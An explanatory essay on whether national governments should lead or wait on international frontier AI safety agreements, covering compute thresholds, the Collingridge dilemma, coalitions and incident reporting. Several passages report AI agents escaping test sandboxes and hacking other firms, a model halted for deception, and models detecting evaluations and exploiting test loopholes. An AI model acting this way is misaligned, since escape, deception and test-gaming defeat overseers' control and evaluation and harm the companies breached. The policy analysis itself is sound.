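# Should national governments lead or wait on international frontier AI safety agreements?

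## What it means for a government to lead or to wait

Since 2023, governments have been discussing common rules for the most capable AI systems, but they disagree about when to make them. Some want to start building international safety agreements now, with whichever countries are willing. Others would wait until researchers understand the risks better, until the United States and China are ready to join, or until some event forces governments to act.

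Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and those about to be built. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England adopted much the same definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but added narrower systems with harmful capabilities. Because the frontier moves, a rule has to specify how regulators would recognise a frontier model. Drafters usually use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the rule applies. More training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and it is far easier to measure than danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compiles the thresholds adopted or proposed by then. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP and President Biden's 2023 executive order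 set one at 10²⁶, while some treaty drafters proposed thresholds as low as 10²¹, a hundred thousand times below the American figure.

No country can cover frontier AI systems with its own rules alone. A company can train a model in one country, on chips from a supply chain that runs through several others, and sell access to it almost everywhere. If someone uses the model for a cyberattack, the victims may live under a government that had no say in how the company tested it. The leading developers are mostly in the United States and China, and five US cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Most other states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI meaningfully, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall argue in *We can't wait for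 an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), and many will import rules that others wrote. Even Britain, which runs a large institute for testing advanced models, depends on what foreign companies and the US government let it see. In September 2026 the institute wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

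The United States, which has the most control over the technology, has a version of the same problem. When the State Department signed a declaration with nine partners in November 2026, it said that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone," where "SI" stands for the Trump administration's term "Super Intelligence" (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). The declaration concerns supply chains, not the safety of models. Scholefield and colleagues give competition as another reason to act jointly on safety, because a government that fears falling behind has a motive to let its developers cut corners, and a rival's domestic law does not remove that motive.

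### Kinds of agreement

Governments have several instruments to choose from. The table runs from the weakest in law to the strongest.

| Kind of agreement | What it obliges a state to do | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Nothing in law; the government puts its name to shared aims and risks embarrassment if it ignores them | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Incident channel | Tell the other parties about serious AI failures or attacks, through agreed contacts | Information-sharing between Britain and Canada, renewed in 2026 |
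| Shared testing standard | Test models by a common method and accept results that partners obtain with it | The international network of AI safety institutes, which so far shares methods |
| Binding treaty | Carry out specified duties under international law, usually by changing domestic law | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI, 2024 |
| International agency | Pay for a standing body, report to it and, in the stronger designs, admit its inspectors | International Atomic Energy Agency; AI has no equivalent |

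An agreement's legal force is an imperfect guide to its effect. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an international body that would certify that states comply with agreed standards. To keep its certificate, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with states that lack one. A government could find this arrangement much harder to ignore than a treaty with vague duties. Many treaties start with vague duties. Under a framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, the parties accept broad obligations first and negotiate specific ones later, in protocols.

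Testing is the least familiar rung. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models. Ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, set up a network of these institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science a year later, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members share knowledge about evaluation. Accepting each other's results would be a larger step, but it may be unavoidable. The most thorough tests need access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearance, so perhaps only the institute in the developer's home country can run them. Other governments would then have to trust its findings or go without them.

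Two governments could also both support "an international agency" and still disagree widely about what it should do. The agency that Chesterman and Hall propose would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build expertise, but it would not license every model. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes could halt the development of a model above a compute threshold if the risks were unacceptable.

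### Leading, waiting and preparing

Leading means acting before the major powers agree. The least demanding way is to convene other governments, as Britain did at Bletchley. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened like-minded ministers in September 2026, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). A government can also propose text, as the leaders of Finland and Norway did that month with a joint statement on frontier models. Or it can form a coalition of willing states that begins without the rest and lets them join later. Chesterman and Hall propose a coalition made up largely of middle powers, states with diplomatic and economic weight that are neither the United States nor China. Their candidates include Britain, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states.

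The remaining way to lead is for a government to restrict its own developers or its own use of AI before rivals promise to do the same. How much it gives up depends on its position. A cap on very large training runs would heavily restrict developers in the United States but have almost no effect in a country where nobody is planning one. Chesterman (2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*) found this pattern in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where states more capable of deploying such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. An observer can therefore learn little from a government's offer to lead without knowing what that government would have to stop doing.

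Waiting means holding back from international commitments until some condition is met, and three different conditions come up.

- A government can wait for evidence, on the ground that nobody can yet write a good rule. The science gives it some support. Britain's own institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, as Scholefield and colleagues report.
- It can wait for the major powers, since an agreement without the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers.
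- It can wait for a crisis, on the theory that states build serious institutions only after a disaster.

Chesterman holds that theory as an account of how states have usually behaved. It is compatible with his and Hall's argument that governments should build institutions before an AI catastrophe, because that argument is about how states ought to behave.

These waits end in different ways. Evidence accumulates, so a government waiting for it can be partly satisfied. The major powers either join or they don't. A crisis can come at any time, and the wait for one ends only after it has done its damage. In each case, a government that is really waiting can name what would end the wait, which distinguishes it from one that has said no. In September 2026, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, praised a voluntary accord between the White House and AI companies as "far better than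 waiting years for some international agreement that would probably never happen." In this remark, quoted by the journalist David Sanger (2026), Sacks gives no condition under which he would want such an agreement, which is closer to refusing than to waiting.

A third option is to prepare, which means drafting texts, building testing bodies and agreeing on triggers now, and leaving binding commitments for later. A trigger is a condition, such as a model showing a particular capability in tests, that the parties write down in advance along with what they will do when someone observes it. For example, under the memorandum in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two countries' institutes share findings on what frontier models can do and may exchange staff.

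The lines between preparing and leading, and between preparing and waiting, are blurry. A government that drafts and circulates a treaty is preparing, but it is also leading if it asks others to sign now. If a government announces preparations but never funds the testers or settles the triggers, it is waiting.

"Cautious" is the most confusing of these terms because people use it for two opposite things. OpenAI ended work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model showed high levels of what the company labels deception. Sanger wrote that OpenAI "decided to take the cautious route," meaning restraint in building AI. A minister who declines to sign a treaty because the science is unsettled is also being cautious, but this restraint in making rules leaves developers free to carry on. To keep the two meanings separate, this section uses "cautious policy" for restraint in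 rule-making under uncertainty and "precaution" for restraint of the technology under uncertainty.

Leading and waiting can both go wrong. Chesterman compares the 2001 American moratorium, which put the country behind in stem-cell research, with the two decades in which governments did little about the harms of social media.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the argument over timing goes back to David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

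Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could have changed it easily, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or the scale of air pollution that followed. Decades later everyone could see the effects, but the car had become very hard to change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, states this reasoning as a formal dilemma. Acting early fails because predictions are unreliable (the "prediction horn"), and reacting to consequences as they unfold fails because the technology has grown rigid (the "control horn").

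The rigidity has several causes. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing them too. People and companies develop an interest in the technology and resist changes to it, a point that *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes central to its restatement. Genus and Stirling also point to competition, including between nation-states, which later writers on Collingridge tend to leave out. Rivals who all expect the same future concentrate on getting there first and stop looking at alternatives.

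The dilemma gives both sides of the frontier AI debate an argument. Those who want governments to lead fear that AI will become too hard to control, and those who want them to wait fear acting before its effects can be predicted. The dilemma doesn't settle which fear is better founded, but it does show that waiting for evidence carries a risk even if the evidence arrives. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), the case for intervening can weaken with time in a system where harms spread quickly from one part to the next, because a late intervention may be well informed but no longer work.

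However, the dilemma fits international agreements less well than domestic rules. Collingridge assumes that control is easy early on, which requires someone able to exercise it. Chesterman observes that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, and that the states and companies with power may have little incentive to use it towards a common end. Early control may therefore still be very hard, even if it is easier than late control.

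Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Some proposed AI treaties already contain clauses that allow this kind of correction. A draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise the compute threshold, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months.

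Croy objects that the remedy brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. Correctable decisions cost more, and nobody can judge how much extra to pay without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. If no one in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, no one could have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. He also thinks the dilemma is too stark, because knowledge grows gradually and most technologies are partly understood. While knowledge is limited, he argues, it makes sense to pursue several options, including some correctable ones. Preparing suits that middle position well, but Croy's objection about cost still applies, since a government has to decide how many testers to hire before it knows what they will find.

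Some of the missing knowledge became available in 2026. According to Sanger, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools and little supervision, escaped the sealed environments in which companies were testing them and hacked into other companies, and developers found out about virtually all such cases afterwards. American state legislators called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). More than 1,300 frontier developers and corporate leaders had warned in July that they might be close to automating AI research, as the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September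 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models. Each company decided for itself, and no agreement between governments required competitors in other countries to do the same.

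## Arguments for leading early, and the objections

### Lead time

Most people who want governments to start now begin by noting that international institutions take years to build, while AI capabilities change within months. If a government starts building only after a disaster, the technology will have moved on again by the time it finishes, so they argue it should start while it is still unsure that a disaster is coming. Chesterman and Hall make this argument in their essay for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. They write that legislatures, regulators and courts are all falling behind, and that building guardrails in advance is almost always cheaper than repairing the damage, though they give no figures for the claim about cost.

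There is good evidence that institutions are slow to build. Haydn Belfield expects that the bodies he proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) may take years or decades to build, and the international regime for nuclear energy took decades. Funding is slow too. In May 2024, 25 AI scientists and governance experts asked governments for fast-acting oversight bodies with much larger budgets, noting that the US AI Safety Institute had $10 million a year while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024). In November 2026 the equivalent American body still had about $10 million, roughly an eighth of what Britain's AI Security Institute gets (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

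The British institute also found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Its staff then spent five months designing, building and securing their hardest cyberattack test, a simulated company network. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, the first time the staff used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Comparing the five months with the five hours doesn't give a rate of progress, and the network had no human defenders. But an international standard that relied on this test would have needed replacing almost at once.

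On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about their concern (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they also wrote that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

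Their main reason is that AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next models. At OpenAI, the average researcher now directs AI agents whose daily output equals almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the letter. The directors acknowledge that they don't know when progress will speed up or by how much. They add that it could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of the figures are the developers' own estimates.

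Suppose that an institution takes *L* years to build and a disaster will happen *T* years from now. If governments wait for the disaster before they start, the institution will be ready *L* years after it. If they start today, it will be ready *L* − *T* years after the disaster, or in time if *T* is at least *L*. Starting today helps even if nobody knows *T*. But if *T* is 1 and *L* is 10, the institution will still be nine years late. Faster AI progress therefore weakens the case for a large treaty body and strengthens the case for something governments can build in a year.

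The policy researcher Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, cites the same difference in speeds as an argument against treaties. Negotiations take years, during which governments will repeatedly change their minds about what AI is and why it matters. The EU's AI Act, his example, began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. When AI became prominent, ministers and heads of government took over, the compromises that officials had reached lost much of their value, and the act almost failed. An international text that begins with deepfakes and jobs would face the same risk once governments start to care about military advantage.

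This objection is much stronger against detailed texts than against the capacity to act. Trained testers and working contacts between governments are useful whichever risk arrives first. Leicht himself expects leaders to settle AI agreements in hurried crisis meetings, and he wants narrow proposals to be ready "in the drawer" when they do. He therefore agrees with Chesterman and Hall that work should start before a disaster, but he doubts that governments will commit themselves before one. Chatham House raises the same doubt when it argues that a crisis may be what makes agreement possible.

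### Writing the first draft

Negotiators usually amend an existing text rather than start again, and the first text sets the definitions that everyone else then argues over. A state that drafts early can therefore get better terms than its power would secure later. Chesterman and Hall warn that many states will import AI rules rather than write their own.

Britain is trying to use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to write the first draft of an international AI agreement. Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in November 2027. It would cover human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the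 sand*.

The spread of one compute threshold gives the argument some support. The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 order outlasted the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. South Korea's rules use roughly 10²⁶ as a reference point, and a Chinese standards framework has a tier for advanced systems near the same mark. A bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The drafters may have settled on this level independently, since the largest training runs in 2024 were still below 10²⁶ and it was a natural place to draw a line. The United States, which went first, was also home to most of the leading developers, so its example is weak evidence of what Canada or Finland could achieve.

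Britain's record as a first drafter is mixed. After Bletchley it led 28 countries and the EU in launching an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credits the report with achieving a great deal quickly, but notes its narrow scope, limited participation and short initial mandate. The UN was already moving towards its own process. By 2026 the British-launched report had reached its second annual edition, with more than 100 authors, and a UN scientific panel was due to present preliminary findings in Geneva.

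Britain had less lasting success with the political agenda. When the G7 leaders met in Canada in June 2025, they mostly left out the governance of leading AI models and issued a statement on AI for prosperity (Shamir and Khullar, 2025, *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*). Leicht thinks this happened because Britain could choose the subject of the AI summits only while few other governments cared about it, and once more of them did, they stopped going along with the British focus on safety. If he's right, a first drafter loses influence as the subject comes to seem more important.

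A more basic objection is that a treaty binds only its parties, so one written without the United States and China may bind none of the countries that matter. Leicht thinks that most AI agreements without the United States would be "a farce", because of the American hold on developers and computing power. Supporters can reply that a treaty sometimes changes the behaviour of states outside it, as campaigners say the landmine treaty has. Governments can also choose a forum that includes both powers, as Britain has done with the G20. But belonging to a forum doesn't mean that a country wants an agreement, and Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

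The United States and China are also writing their own texts. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's members that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. If it does, a middle power that circulates its own text may be asking others to risk their place in Pax Silica.

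Governments could also draft a text now and keep it ready for a change in American politics. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the Senate majority is 56 to 44, and approving a treaty takes two-thirds of the senators present. The president would also have to negotiate the treaty first. American legislators are more likely to borrow an international standard for a domestic bill than to approve the agreement that contains it. Early drafting therefore looks most worthwhile for technical matters such as thresholds, test methods and the definition of an incident, which a government can adopt without joining an agreement.

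### Market access

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think that middle powers can also apply pressure. In an essay for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they propose that a group of countries make access to their combined markets conditional on safety requirements. These would include compulsory testing before deployment and independent audits. Their candidates include India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

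1. AI companies want to sell in these countries.
2. The combined markets are worth more to a company than the tests and audits would cost it.
3. The governments can credibly threaten to exclude a company that refuses.
4. So companies will accept the requirements, even if Washington and Beijing never agree to them.

Other countries could benefit too, because a company that sells much the same model everywhere has to fix a dangerous flaw only once. Brookings acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

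The third premise is the weakest. If a government excludes a model, its own hospitals, companies and ministries lose the use of it. Martijn Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the US government made two of America's most capable models unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. Brookings explains that an export-control directive had required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Other governments had no say in that loss, but a coalition that closed its market would be choosing a similar one, perhaps for much longer.

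Washington could also retaliate. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed middle-power effort would provoke a reaction, and lists possible measures such as licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. Middle powers would find it hard to reduce this exposure quickly. For example, Japan's Noetra project, which is meant to give the country its own AI models for robotics, is planned to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

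The American industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and other essential products. This probably gives them more leverage than access to their consumers does, but Brookings advises against using it as pressure because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

Leicht goes further, arguing that middle powers have no leverage. In his view, their governments care and know less about AI than those they hope to constrain, and the great powers would see any joint effort as a ploy to catch up. Part of his 2025 argument is out of date. Britain now has a better-funded testing body than the United States, and its prime minister has put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. But Britain's expertise depends on access to new models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld access to its latest one in September 2026 (AJ Bell,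 *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

A company may also be unable to comply with a foreign government's demand to test its models. As of October 2026, the Trump administration had not published its framework for vetting models, and Adam Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a demand for such testing would amount to a ban on American models. Auditors based in the United States might offer a way round this, if other governments trusted them.

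Even full compliance with a condition on sales would leave two gaps. First, the condition applies only when a company sells something. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the British letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The risk that most worries the institute's directors, AI systems building their successors with little human involvement, could arise entirely before release. Second, anyone can download some near-frontier Chinese models at almost no cost, and a government can't easily keep these out by refusing a company permission to sell.

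The proposal still works when a large market makes modest demands. A company that can satisfy the EU with an audit and prompt reports of serious incidents has little reason to leave. A demand to slow development would be harder to enforce. One adviser said in Ottawa that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips to back it up (BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*).

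### Allies first, adversaries later

Belfield's plan centres on the supply of chips. It starts with the United States and its allies, who already cooperate on testing and export controls, and uses access to advanced chips to draw others in. He argues that allies can agree sooner than rivals, that a working regime gives outsiders something definite to join, and that their need for chips gives them a reason to join it. He proposes four institutions, each built up in phases.

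| Institution | Phases, in order |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Risk assessments before frontier training runs; better security; usage reports and data centre audits; official decisions on release |
| International AI Agency | First evaluations; a network of safety institutes; safeguards developed through summits; monitoring of compliance; trial audits and inspections of data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement | A registry of advanced chips; chain of custody and random audits; safety features on the chips; extension to reinforce the agency's safeguards |
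| US-led partnership to build frontier AI | Agreement on a pilot; the pilot; gradual growth; absorption of remaining projects; agreements with adversaries |

The partnership would be entirely new, and the chips agreement would add a registry to existing export controls. Domestic regulation and the agency would build on reporting duties and safety institutes that governments had set up by 2024. For example, a company that already has to notify its government of a large training run would later have to submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission. The chips agreement would provide enforcement, because a company that refused oversight could not gather enough chips for a frontier run, and a state without a certified regime could not import them. Belfield thinks this is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies. By comparison, the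 dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

He says the plan depends on the assumption that AI training needs huge concentrations of chips. If better algorithms or training spread across many sites made those concentrations unnecessary, controlling chips would matter much less. Enforcement is already uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, has faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

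The order of the phases raises a separate problem, because China, whose agreement is hardest to get, comes last. Until then, a group of its rivals would be pooling their frontier training and deciding who may buy chips. Belfield argues that an allied project would be less adversarial than a purely national one, but China might see little difference between them.

The risk of leaving China until last depends partly on how far it is behind the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to follow, so the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. This supports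 Belfield's early phases, which restrict only the allies' own developers. It is a weaker argument for postponing talks with China for a long time, because a model seven months behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

The plan also needs an American government that wants to lead it. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in France, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum in early July. Chesterman and Hall reply that such a forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise, but they object that Altman left out the UN, where every country has a seat. These proposals start from the same group of countries as Belfield's plan but are less specific about what members would have to accept. Belfield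 lists audits, inspections and conditions on chip imports.

Some experts who met in Ottawa that week wanted a coalition separate from both superpowers. One said that staff at frontier companies doubted whether the American government was a reliable partner. "Allies first" therefore has two versions. A US-led coalition would include the main developers and the chips, but the US government has dismissed international guardrails. A middle-power coalition would have willing members, but they don't control the main developers or the chips.

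Governments have also begun to depart from Belfield's order. According to GCSP, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. They were discussing this one narrow risk although the allies had not yet built an inspectorate. Allies can still usefully work out testing and audit methods among themselves first, but they have little reason to put off talking to China until they finish.

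### Starting with incident reports

The GCSP commentary makes a general case for narrow agreements of this kind. Governments that disagree about almost everything else fear the same four dangers: AI-driven escalation in cyberspace, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators can't control. States have rarely begun governing a new technology with a comprehensive regime. They usually adopt some practical ways to reduce risk and build on them. The commentary therefore proposes that states start with a few instruments that address only the four dangers: a shared compute threshold, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

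Under the reporting proposal, a company would have about 72 hours to notify the authorities of a critical safety incident. The suggested definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failures of biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, behaviour outside intended limits, and significant loss of control. Much of this already has a basis in domestic law. New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours, California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. Governments would mainly have to align their definitions and agree on when to share reports with one another.

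"Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad a definition. It could describe a trivial error or a serious escape, so companies would either flood the authorities with reports or decide for themselves what counts. If the 72 hours run from discovery, the deadline also does nothing to make companies look harder for escapes, and Sanger reported that developers discovered virtually all of the 2026 escapes only afterwards. Similar questions have come up within Britain. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ministers were asked in a letter published by UK Parliament what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

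The commentary cites aviation, nuclear power and public health as industries that adopted such reporting without waiting for treaties. This may be true of reports to national regulators, but states accepted a general duty to notify one another of nuclear accidents only in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The AI proposal would require governments to accept a similar duty before a comparable AI accident, which is harder than copying the nuclear industry's practice.

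A limited first agreement can also become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* warns of ending up with "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability". Governments could reduce this risk by writing the next step into the first agreement, such as a date on which voluntary reporting becomes compulsory. They would probably find that harder to negotiate than the reporting itself, since some would be signing because the reporting was voluntary.

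Incident reporting nevertheless avoids most of Leicht's objections. It is narrow, can stand alone, and doesn't require a company to open its models to foreign inspectors. It would also give governments that are waiting for better evidence some of that evidence, although governments may withhold reports that would reveal a weakness to a rival.

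## Arguments for waiting, and the replies

### Uncertainty about the pace of progress

Governments can agree to report incidents without knowing how capable the next models will be, but they need some idea of this to agree on limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds little consensus among experts on how AI will develop by 2030 and presents four OECD scenarios as plausible.

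| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can work on a computer but struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer from general directions | Moore's law |
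| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people in cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The right agreement depends on which of these futures occurs. If progress stalls, a treaty with inspectors and a cap on training would burden everyone to protect against systems that never arrive. If it accelerates, sharing incident reports would be far too little. A negotiator could easily make the wrong choice today, and treaties are hard to undo, so there is a case for waiting until some of the scenarios can be ruled out.

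Forecasters disagree just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date for artificial general intelligence was 2050, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The AI Futures Project, another forecasting group, tracks the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that this length was doubling every four to four and a half months. The Safety Report, whose evidence ends in December 2025, gives a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. If AI systems could complete half-hour tasks today, they would be able to complete 40-hour tasks in nearly four years at the slower rate and in a little over two at the faster one.

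Some of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general intelligence requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could become very good at hacking or AI research long before it met that standard.

Supporters of early action reply that if nobody knows how fast progress will be, it may be very fast. The Safety Report describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists skilled at prediction, gave 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These are probabilities of rapid progress, not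 of disaster, but a government that accepts even the lowest of them can't plan only for slower progress.

On at least one measure, forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Experts in a study that the Safety Report cites gave even odds that AI models would score 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, corrected its hardest tier in June 2026, and that September QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on that tier. Mathematics may be unusual, though, and experts disagree about how far such gains carry over to other work.

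Waiting may not settle the question either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The public also knows little about the models that companies use internally. A government that wants to wait for better evidence therefore has to pay for testers and secure access to models, or it may know no more in three years than it does now. The report recommends no particular policy, but concludes that governments need contingency plans for several scenarios. Uncertainty is a good reason not to rely entirely on one elaborate treaty, but governments should still have plans ready in case AI advances quickly.

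### Rules that age badly

A rule that is sensible when governments write it can be wrong two years later. Compute thresholds, such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order, are the clearest example. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk and places extra obligations on the developer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the threshold will matter more than the word "presumes" suggests, because it gives companies and regulators a definite cutoff.

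As companies train larger models, a fixed compute threshold meant for a handful of leading models soon applies to many that are well behind the frontier. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* placed the frontier at 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁶ above it. By February 2026, according to the Safety Report, the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶. The computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, or tenfold in roughly 17 months.

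Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let dangerous models fall below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous capability takes *C* operations to train today, and training becomes *g* times more efficient every year. After *t* years, the same capability takes *C* ÷ *g*ᵗ operations. The Safety Report estimates *g* at two to six, while *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from three to 60. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours restraining AI development. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

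| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the capability takes only 10²⁵ FLOP | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering this capability almost immediately, and the EU's would stop covering it after the time shown in the second column. At the highest rate, even the 10²¹ FLOP threshold that Miotti and Wasil proposed for a treaty would stop covering it within three years.

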